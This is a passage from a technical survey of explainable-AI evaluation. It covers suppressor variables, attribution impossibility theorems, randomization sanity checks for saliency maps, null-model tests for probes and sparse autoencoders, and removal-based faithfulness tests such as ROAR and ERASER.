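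*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may use age to adjust each reading. If normal pressure rises with age, the model will give age a negative weight. A doctor who saw that weight might conclude that ageing protects people from the disease, although it has no effect on their risk.

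This problem also affects common explanation methods. In the first row of the table, SHAP gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −3 if it draws its substitute values independently. LIME's scores are roughly proportional to the model's weights. The nearest point at which the decision flips is x₁ = 3.5 and x₂ = 3.5, so a counterfactual explanation would recommend changing both features, even though changing x₂ cannot affect the real outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods perform poorly when suppressors are present. Choosing an interpretable model does not help either, since the model here is already a sum of two terms.

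Some methods do give x₂ a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the training data. In the example, the output is z, which is unrelated to x₂. Wilming and colleagues attribute these methods' success to their use of correlations in the data, which cannot be found from the model alone.

Whether a large score for x₂ is wrong depends on the question it is meant to answer. If a clerk mistypes x₂, the output changes, so x₂ matters to the calculation. But if the noise increases by 1, both features increase by 1 and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues argue that such cases make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. A developer deciding which inputs to drop needs to know that the model would be less accurate without x₂, while a doctor looking for something to treat needs to know that x₂ has no connection with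 the disease. The same ambiguity affects discrimination cases. A hiring model with a large weight on sex may be favouring one sex or removing the influence of sex from another feature, and we cannot tell which from the weight alone.

The example is idealised. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors always to be completely unrelated to the outcome. When one is slightly related, the correct score is unclear.

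### Several explanations can fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis appeared to find brain activity related to the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that methods for explaining AI produce similar false findings, and distinguishes four ways they fail.

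Estimation error is variation from random seeds, limited data or missing statistical corrections, as in the SHAP runs that ranked different features highest for the same loan applicant. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when an analyst allows only a straight line for a model whose output changes in steps. A mismatch between measure and claim occurs when an analyst measures one thing and reports another. For example, a large weight on age describes the model's formula but does not show that age is related to the disease.

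According to the paper, the remaining failure, non-identifiability, is the deepest. An explanation is non-identifiable when several incompatible candidates tie for the best answers to the questions the analyst has chosen to ask. Better estimates of each candidate's error do not help, because the errors are equal. For the risk score above, one explanation used only age and another used age and address, and both matched every score in the data.

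The paper distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification means that several explanations are consistent with the observed inputs and outputs, as with the risk score. Analysts can reduce it by restricting the explanations they allow, for instance to those that use only inputs the model receives. Overdetermination means that the model contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. The remedy is to test the model further, usually by changing its internal values and observing the effect.

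Overdetermination can leave several explanations that fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output then always equals X. An analyst looking for the circuit, meaning the part of the network that produces this behaviour, tests each candidate by switching off everything else. Either unit alone gives the right output, so "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all pass the test. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both" but gives no reason to choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

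The analyst can test these explanations by forcing A to 1. The network then outputs 1 even when X is 0. If B alone produced the output, forcing A would have made no difference, so that explanation is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, and only "both" remains. More tests can shorten the list of explanations that fit every result, but never lengthen it. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report the whole set of remaining explanations, such as "either pathway suffices", instead of picking one.

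The paper leaves open the objection that a network runs one particular algorithm and so must have one true explanation, but points out that a researcher who holds this view still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm.

Retraining a model can also make an explanation wrong. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two features, such as salary and total income, are nearly identical. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on salary, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on total income. A faithful ranking has to change between these runs, so a stable one must be wrong about one of the models unless it leaves the two features unranked. The proof was checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

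### A score may reveal nothing about nearby inputs

An applicant who sees a positive score for income will probably infer that a higher income would help her. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that such inferences can be no better than guesses. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

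Suppose two models estimate an applicant's chance of approval from income alone. Both give 0.2 at the baseline income of zero and 0.5 at her income of £40,000, so any complete method must give income a score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both. In the first model, the chance rises steadily with income. In the second, it rises to 0.6 at £35,000 and is falling by £40,000. A small raise would therefore increase her chance of approval under the first model but reduce it under the second, even though the scores are the same.

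The theorem makes this general. It supposes that a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output changes as one feature varies near the input, such as "rising" and "falling", and that she may apply any decision rule to the scores. Her specificity is the probability that she accepts the first description when it is true, and her sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Each is for the worst case among the possible models. Then

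specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would have 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second assumption. The proof works by changing a model far from the input, which can give the model any score without altering its behaviour nearby.

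Several cases fall outside the theorem. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores do show how it behaves. The gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes, because it measures their effect. The theorem also does not limit what people can learn by running the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity to a 5 per cent change, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent.

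The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads on a typical model. For a family of very simple curves with randomly chosen shapes, the paper found that the sign of the score pointed the wrong way at least a quarter of the time. It also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, checking whether scores could reveal which direction to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

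### When a local explanation does inform

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user must already know about a model to learn more from an explanation. The user starts with a set of models she considers possible. The model's prediction rules out those that would have given a different output, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it also narrows down the predictions the model could make on a random sample of other inputs. This requirement is weak, since ruling out a single pattern of predictions on that sample can be enough.

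Their theorems, which cover tabular data, show that common methods fail to meet it when the possible models are too varied:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with limited slopes | both the slopes and how fast they change have known limits |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
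| Anchors (a rule that usually gives the same decision) | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer input would change the decision |

A sufficiently complex model can satisfy an explanation by behaving in a particular way on a tiny part of the input space, and do anything elsewhere. Collecting more explanations does not help, because this holds for any finite number of them. Yet people commonly average many SHAP explanations to understand a whole model.

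These results concern what can be concluded with certainty. An analyst who knows how networks usually behave might still draw conclusions that are probably right, and Günther and colleagues leave that possibility to future work. They accept that explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion matters less, but stress that an informative explanation may still not be sufficient for a user's purpose.

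The £45,000 answer to the refused loan applicant illustrates both points. Software usually searches for counterfactuals without guaranteeing that it finds the closest one, so she may learn only that the model would approve her at exactly £45,000. If the bank could guarantee that no smaller change would work, she would learn more, but mainly about which changes would fail. She still would not know whether the model would approve her at £46,000. To tell her that, the bank would have to add a fact about the model itself, such as that a higher income never lowers the chance of approval.

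## Would the same explanation appear if the model had learned nothing?

A randomization test can catch an explanation that misdescribes a model. Researchers destroy what the model has learned and produce the explanation again. If the result is much the same, the explanation cannot have depended on what the model learned. The test is useful mainly because it works even when nobody knows the correct explanation, as is usually the case.

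### Resetting the weights and shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues used two such tests and found that a heatmap can still show an image's outline after the network's learned weights are gone. For the weight test, they produced a heatmap from a trained network, then replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and produced the heatmap again. They continued down the network layer by layer until no learned weights remained, comparing each new heatmap with the original. They also randomized single layers on their own to see which ones a method depends on.

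For the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. They trained a network on the shuffled data until it matched more than 95 per cent of the training labels. Because the labels were now unrelated to the images, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. In their medical example, if somebody assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have shown anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

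Both tests need a measure of similarity, and Adebayo and colleagues used several. Rank correlation is 1 if two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order of importance, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it with the signs of the scores and again without them. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of the edges in them. The main results were:

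| Method | How it produces a heatmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Uses gradients to weight the patterns that the last convolutional layer detects | Passes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Works like the gradient, but discards negative values at each layer on the way back | Fails: no change even with every weight reset |
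| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Fails in the same way |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply a gradient by the pixel values | Mixed: the signs change but the outline stays |

With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps changed visibly but still gave most of the digit a positive score, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

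Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model or training data. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. The methods whose heatmaps resembled it most, Guided Backpropagation and its variants, were also the least sensitive to randomization. Someone who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" may take the outline for the network's reason, even though an edge detector would draw the same outline without using the network.

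A very simple network shows where such edges can come from. It slides a small filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby results were positive. In a uniform area the same results are positive everywhere, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so the edge can show up in the heatmap even if the filter's weights are random.

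### Pure noise gets a good score

Some researchers went on to treat the size of the change as a measure of quality, so that the best method was the one whose heatmaps changed most. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that this rewards noise. For two patches A and B, one of the factors in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

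where σ_AB is their covariance (how far their pixels vary together), σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. If the covariance is 0.5, the factor is 1.01/2.01, or about 0.5. If the covariance is 0, the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Two heatmaps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so they would get a nearly perfect score while containing no information about the network. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their good results.

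Binder and colleagues also argue that resetting a network from the top leaves much of its activity in place, because the lower layers keep their learned weights. If those layers do not respond to some part of the image, the layers above cannot either. In one photograph, the surface of a lake was unimportant both before and after the researchers reset the upper layers.

Parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers tend to remain important too. Suppose two groups of units, equal in size, feed into a unit with random weights, and one group's activations are ten times as large as the other's. If the strong group pushes that unit's value up, the weak group has only about a 3 per cent chance of pushing it up by more than the strong group does, according to Binder and colleagues' formula. A faithful heatmap should therefore keep some of its structure after the reset.

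In some networks, skip connections carry values unchanged past a layer. When researchers reset one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes stayed similar, and so did the heatmap. A similar heatmap was the correct result, because the network's behaviour had barely changed.

Their remaining evidence comes from occlusion tests, which cover the highest-scoring parts of an image and measure how the output changes. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output back through the network in shares, do badly on the weight test, but both did substantially better than the gradient in the occlusion tests. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in this comparison, but anyone can check the argument about noise.

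Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether the explanation changes, not to rank the methods that pass. Their point about the lower layers does not fully explain Guided Backpropagation's failure, since Adebayo and colleagues saw no change even after resetting every layer.

### A different task can reverse the result

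Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer an explanation that also applies when the network is completely reset. Each picture in the standard digit dataset shows one digit on an empty background. A good heatmap highlights the digit for a trained network, and might do so for an untrained one too, because the picture contains nothing else for the network's units to respond to. The two maps would then match even if the method described both networks faithfully.

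They therefore designed tasks for which trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. For one task, they took about half the digits, erased the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell whole digits from incomplete ones. When they gave this network a whole digit, Guided Backpropagation produced a heatmap clearly different from the one for an untrained network.

For another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always named an object from the same group of five, which included the espresso, and that object could be on either side. The trained network was right about 77 per cent of the time. In the examples shown, its heatmaps highlighted only the espresso, while those for an untrained network highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient gave similar results, so both methods passed.

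These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but its earlier failures still matter. If its heatmaps for an ordinary photo classifier look the same with and without training, a developer cannot use them to find out what that classifier has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

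Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

### Repairing the weight test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements for the weight test. One of them, Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test), reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. It also resets the layers from the bottom up, so that the learned lower layers do not preserve the original activity. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, but the overall effect was modest. The largest gap between methods shrank from 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34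 on another.

Efficient MPRT drops similarity measures altogether. It compares how complex the heatmap is before and after a complete reset, on the assumption that a random network should produce a less orderly one. The analyst sorts the pixel scores into bins and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The test score is the relative increase, (H after − H before) / H before. Suppose 90 per cent of a heatmap's pixels fall into one bin and 10 per cent into another. Using natural logarithms, H is 0.325. If resetting the network spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, H rises to 1.386 and the test score is about 3.3.

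This version ranks Guided Backpropagation above the gradient-based methods, which reverses the original finding. It also tends to score random heatmaps lower than the original test did, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) and a version of LRP ranked slightly below them.

Hedström and colleagues then checked how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give stable results after a minor disturbance and react to a severe one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the new versions generally did better than the original, but none of the three scored above 0.74. Every method's heatmaps changed to some degree after randomization, so every method passed the yes/no test. But the rankings depend so much on the version of the test that they are a poor basis for choosing a method.

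Researchers still use the weight test in 2026, sometimes on more than the finished heatmap. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a backward calculation as a distribution over paths from the output to the pixels, and measures how far this distribution moves when the weights are randomized. The distance separates trained from randomized networks even where their heatmaps look alike. A method can therefore be sensitive to what the network learned but lose that information when it adds up the paths ending at each pixel, so a user who receives only the heatmap doesn't get it.

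### Explanations of untrained networks

Other kinds of explanation can also appear when a model's weights are random. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's internal values. Researchers often take an accurate probe as evidence that the network has learned to represent the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested a probe on BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. With 300 sentences from film reviews, the probe still predicted sentiment better than chance. Many individual internal values also correlated with sentiment at the usual significance level, although a standard correction for the number of comparisons would have removed these correlations.

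Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers use them because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's internal values as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Another language model then describes each feature, for example as "legal terminology", based on texts that activate it. The description scores highly if it predicts well where the feature is active.

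In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. The description scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

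The control suggests why random networks do so well. A network with fixed random weights still gives a word the same code each time, so a feature can respond reliably to that word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens (words or parts of words). In the trained models, it became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the randomized models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A description of such a feature may be accurate, but it becomes a quasi-explanation when someone presents it as a discovery about what the model has learned.

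Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed those parts at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while normally trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one version, each feature's direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, so that version could learn something.

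Korznikov and colleagues got more direct evidence by testing autoencoders on artificial data, where the correct features were known. They built the data from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the best found 43 per cent.

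Experiments that change a network's internal values have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites an exhaustive study of toy networks by Méloux and colleagues, which found many incompatible circuits even in random networks. It also cites work by Sutter and colleagues on causal abstraction, a method that matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm and checks the match by intervening. Causal abstraction can also produce explanations for random networks.

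### Testing a result against null models

In all these cases, researchers had compared their results with chance when they should have compared them with a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The analyst first chooses a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy. She then builds a number B of null models, versions of the system that lack the mechanism of interest, and runs the whole procedure on each. The p-value is

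p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe of the real model is 80 per cent accurate and probes of 20 null models all score lower. Then p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one null model reaches 80 per cent, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. The real model is counted in both the numerator and the denominator because, if training had made no difference, it would be one more random draw, with a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest.

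The test is valid for any number of null models, but the number limits how small p can be. With 100, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.01. That is too large if an analyst tests all 12 layers of BERT's standard version, because a simple correction for 12 comparisons lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. She would need at least 240 null models to get below that.

The paper applies the test to probes of BERT, with 100 randomized networks as null models. For sentiment, it used 1,000 film-review sentences and averaged each layer's values over each sentence. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the trained network did not differ significantly from the randomized ones at any layer. If the significance threshold was 0.05, at least five of the 100 randomized networks must have done as well as the trained one at each layer.

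This result shows that the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that training created the information about sentiment. A random network probably does well because its average still reflects which words are in the sentence, and a word like "dreadful" is a strong clue. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the randomized networks grew in the later layers, and a larger study might find that advantage significant.

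The same comparison gave a more positive result for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only probes of the middle layers did significantly better than probes of the randomized networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common category. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

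A finding about geography passed the test. Earlier research had found that probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated this on a small Pythia model. This time the null models kept the learned embeddings (the codes that represent words at the input) and had random weights everywhere else. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the final layers. The model had therefore learned something about location beyond what was in its embeddings.

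The choice of null model determines what a positive result means. Outperforming a completely random network shows that training mattered somewhere, but showing that the later layers contributed requires a comparison with a network that is random except for its learned embeddings. Analysts can also reset a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a checkpoint from partway through training.

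Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, show how much of a measurement a null model can account for. An attention head is a part of a language model that combines information from different words. Its output for a word often points in a similar direction to the "value" vector it computes from that word alone, and some designs remove this apparently redundant component. As a null model, Basavaraj and Kumar compared the output with value vectors from earlier words. Across 5,408 heads in nine models, similarity to these vectors accounted for 48 to 63 per cent of the original similarity.

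They then trained small models from scratch to see whether removing the component helped. Doing so slightly reduced the prediction error, while using an arbitrary direction instead made no detectable difference. This supported the design, although the original measurement had exaggerated the case for it.

### What researchers should report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a workflow for reporting explanations. Applied to the part-of-speech experiment, it would look like this:

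| Step | In the part-of-speech experiment |
|---|---|
| State what the explanation covers, which forms it may take and how to measure its errors | Linear probes of each BERT layer, judged by how accurately they classify the words in a stated set of sentences |
| Report the remaining error | How often the best probe is still wrong |
| Check whether other explanations fit equally well, and report all that do | Whether the accuracy could come from the words themselves |
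| Estimate the uncertainty | How much the accuracy varies with the sentences and random seeds |
| Compare with null models | Accuracy on 100 randomized networks |
| State the scope of the claim | The information is present in the middle layers, which does not show that BERT uses it |

The workflow need not take much compute, since many null models require no retraining and some require no more than running the model once. Researchers can still choose a question that suits their favourite explanation, but readers can see the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and studies of how well people understand explanations.

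Other researchers make null models a condition of using a method. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which presents a way to read a model's neurons, lists nine checks for each new model or set of prompts. Two are comparisons with null results, and if either fails, nobody should interpret the neurons. The other seven only describe where the readings hold.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

An explanation meant to show what a model has learned must depend on what it has learned. It should therefore pass a randomization test, provided that the randomization removes the learned behaviour. Passing doesn't establish that the explanation is correct, as the high scores for noise suggest.

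Developers can also adjust a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for gradient × input and LRP by considering the gradients for all possible labels, not only the chosen one, and setting the scores of irrelevant pixels to zero. The paper says this may improve the heatmaps, but passing the tests does not show that it does. The paper also calls for less disruptive tests, since a network with random weights is very different from one that anybody would use. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment is closer to such a test, because all its networks had learned to tell cats from dogs and differed only in the clues they used.

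Even a large and consistent change does not show that a heatmap is correct. Suppose a method produces faithful heatmaps, but a programming error turns each one upside down. When the network's weights are randomized, the upside-down heatmaps change exactly as much as the correct ones would, so their rank correlations are identical. The method still passes the test, even though its heatmaps highlight the wrong part of almost every image.

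## Does the explanation predict how the model behaves?

An upside-down heatmap can pass a randomization test even though it highlights the wrong pixels. If the highlighted pixels mattered most, covering them would lower the network's confidence more than covering other pixels would. Researchers can check this by covering pixels and running the network again. They can also set up a test case where they already know the correct explanation, or test whether people who have seen an explanation can predict the model's next outputs.

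### Removing the parts that the explanation marks

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes two removal tests that have become standard for heatmaps. The deletion test blanks out pixels from the highest score to the lowest and records the network's confidence in its original answer along the way. Suppose the confidence is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 when 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the pixels are gone, an average of about 0.27. A different heatmap for the same photograph gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, an average of about 0.57. The first heatmap does better because it ranked the pixels that the network needed closer to the top. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a higher average is better. Researchers usually report these averages as areas under a curve.

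Petsiuk and colleagues prefer these tests to comparing a heatmap with a human-drawn box around the object, because a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two similar measures. Write m(x) for the model's confidence in its original answer when it reads the whole text x, and r for the words that the explanation marks. Then

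comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency gap = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence falls to 0.30 without the words the explanation marks, and is 0.85 with those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the prediction depended on the marked words. The sufficiency gap is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so those words were nearly enough on their own. The two measures can also disagree. If a review contains "superb" twice and the explanation marks it once, the sufficiency gap may be small and comprehensiveness close to zero, because removing the marked "superb" leaves the other one in place.

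When an explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over several cut-offs, from the top 1 per cent of words to the top 50 per cent. They do the same for random scores to check whether a result is better than chance. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, for example, the sufficiency gap was 0.226 for gradient scores and 0.224 for random scores, so by this measure the gradient scores were no better than chance.

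On a set of film reviews, the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, agreed more closely than LIME's scores with the words people had marked, so they were the more plausible explanation. But they were less faithful as measured by comprehensiveness, scoring 0.129 against LIME's 0.187.

The model being explained also affects the scores. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested SHAP explanations of a classifier for judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They trained a second version with an extra penalty meant to reduce social stereotypes. It classified cases equally well, but SHAP's sufficiency was worse in all five training runs. Shuffling the word pairs behind the penalty had the same effect, so stereotypes were not the cause. The sufficiency score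 alone cannot show whether SHAP describes the new version less accurately or the new version performs worse on fragments of a judgment.

### What retraining fixes, and what it changes

When a model's confidence falls in a removal test, the removed part may have been important, or the altered input may be too strange. Every removal test has this problem, because models train on complete judgments and ordinary photographs, not on a handful of words or an image full of grey holes.

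Removal can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the first pixels added to a plain canvas form an oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image, which has fewer sharp edges. For the deletion test, they replace pixels with a constant colour because a good network can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

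Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem. A standard network correctly classified 76.68 per cent of photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. When the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks from scratch on images altered in this way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had survived, but the original network could not use it.

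RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains new networks on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the method found pixels that carried information about the label. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both score several noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad measures how much the scores vary.

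However, ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the heatmaps describe. Suppose a bank's model uses salary and ignores total income, which is nearly identical. A faithful explanation ranks salary first. If the bank removes salary and retrains, the new model can use total income and be just as accurate, so the explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the inputs carrying the same information are removed, and they remove increasing shares of the input partly for this reason. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model.

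In an artificial example from the same paper, only four of 16 features carry information about the label, and a deliberately bad ranking puts the other 12 first. Removing those 12 quickly lowers accuracy if the model isn't retrained, but with retraining, accuracy stays the same until informative features are removed too. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score. But all 16 features contain the same noise, so the 12 are suppressor variables, and the original model generally does depend on them. The test without retraining detects that dependence, and ROAR shows that a new model could do without the 12 features.

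ROAR also favours heatmaps that highlight solid regions over those that highlight scattered pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using any heatmap. Retrained networks still identified the species 71 per cent of the time when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28 per cent of the time when they formed a single random rectangle. A network can easily fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a large hole can hide the bird's whole head. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well on ROAR, since Hooker and colleagues observed that both tend to remove whole objects.

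Song and colleagues then smoothed existing heatmaps without using the network or the image. This cannot add information about the network, because of the data processing inequality. Yet one kind of smoothing improved the average ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 76. The figures were 76 and 78 for ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the side effects of removal. Some of the improvements were small, and results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found a similar effect, with smoothing bringing one method's ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

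A proof by Song and colleagues uses an example with two pixels. The first always equals the label, and the second is random. One attribution method marks either pixel, depending on the model. Another ignores the model and always marks the first pixel. ROAR gives a better score to the method that ignores the model, because removing the first pixel always destroys the information about the label. A good ROAR score therefore shows that a method found informative parts of the data, but the model may not have used those parts.

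### The right output by a different route

Even without retraining, the network may reach its original answer in a new way. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting. To show that it can happen, they used an optimiser to search for heatmaps with the highest possible insertion scores. On one ImageNet network, these maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best established method. The optimised maps were fragmented and noisy.

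They next checked whether these scores depended on the parts of the network behind the original prediction. A convolutional network has many channels, each of which detects one pattern across the image. For every photograph, Zhang and McMillan switched off channels in a late layer, each time choosing the one whose loss reduced confidence most, until confidence had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

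ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with them on.

If a score falls from 0.80 to 0.32, ρ is 0.4. A value close to 1 means the heatmap keeps nearly all of its score without the channels that supported the original prediction.

On two networks, ρ was between about 0.36 and 0.46 for established methods, compared with 0.79 and 0.82 for the optimised maps. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed the scores, so the choice of channels mattered. In a further test, the same kind of optimisation, starting from a completely black image, made convolutional networks output a requested category in at least 92.8 per cent of attempts, although there was nothing in the image to recognise.

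The experiment shows that a top insertion score is not enough to establish faithfulness. It does not show that ordinary heatmaps exploit rerouting as much as these maps, which came from a search for high scores. The measure ρ also has limits, because setting channels to zero can put the network in an unnatural state, as blanking out pixels can, and no particular value of ρ separates faithful maps from unfaithful ones. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, a similar measure did not separate the optimised maps from those produced by two established methods.

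### Tests with a planted answer

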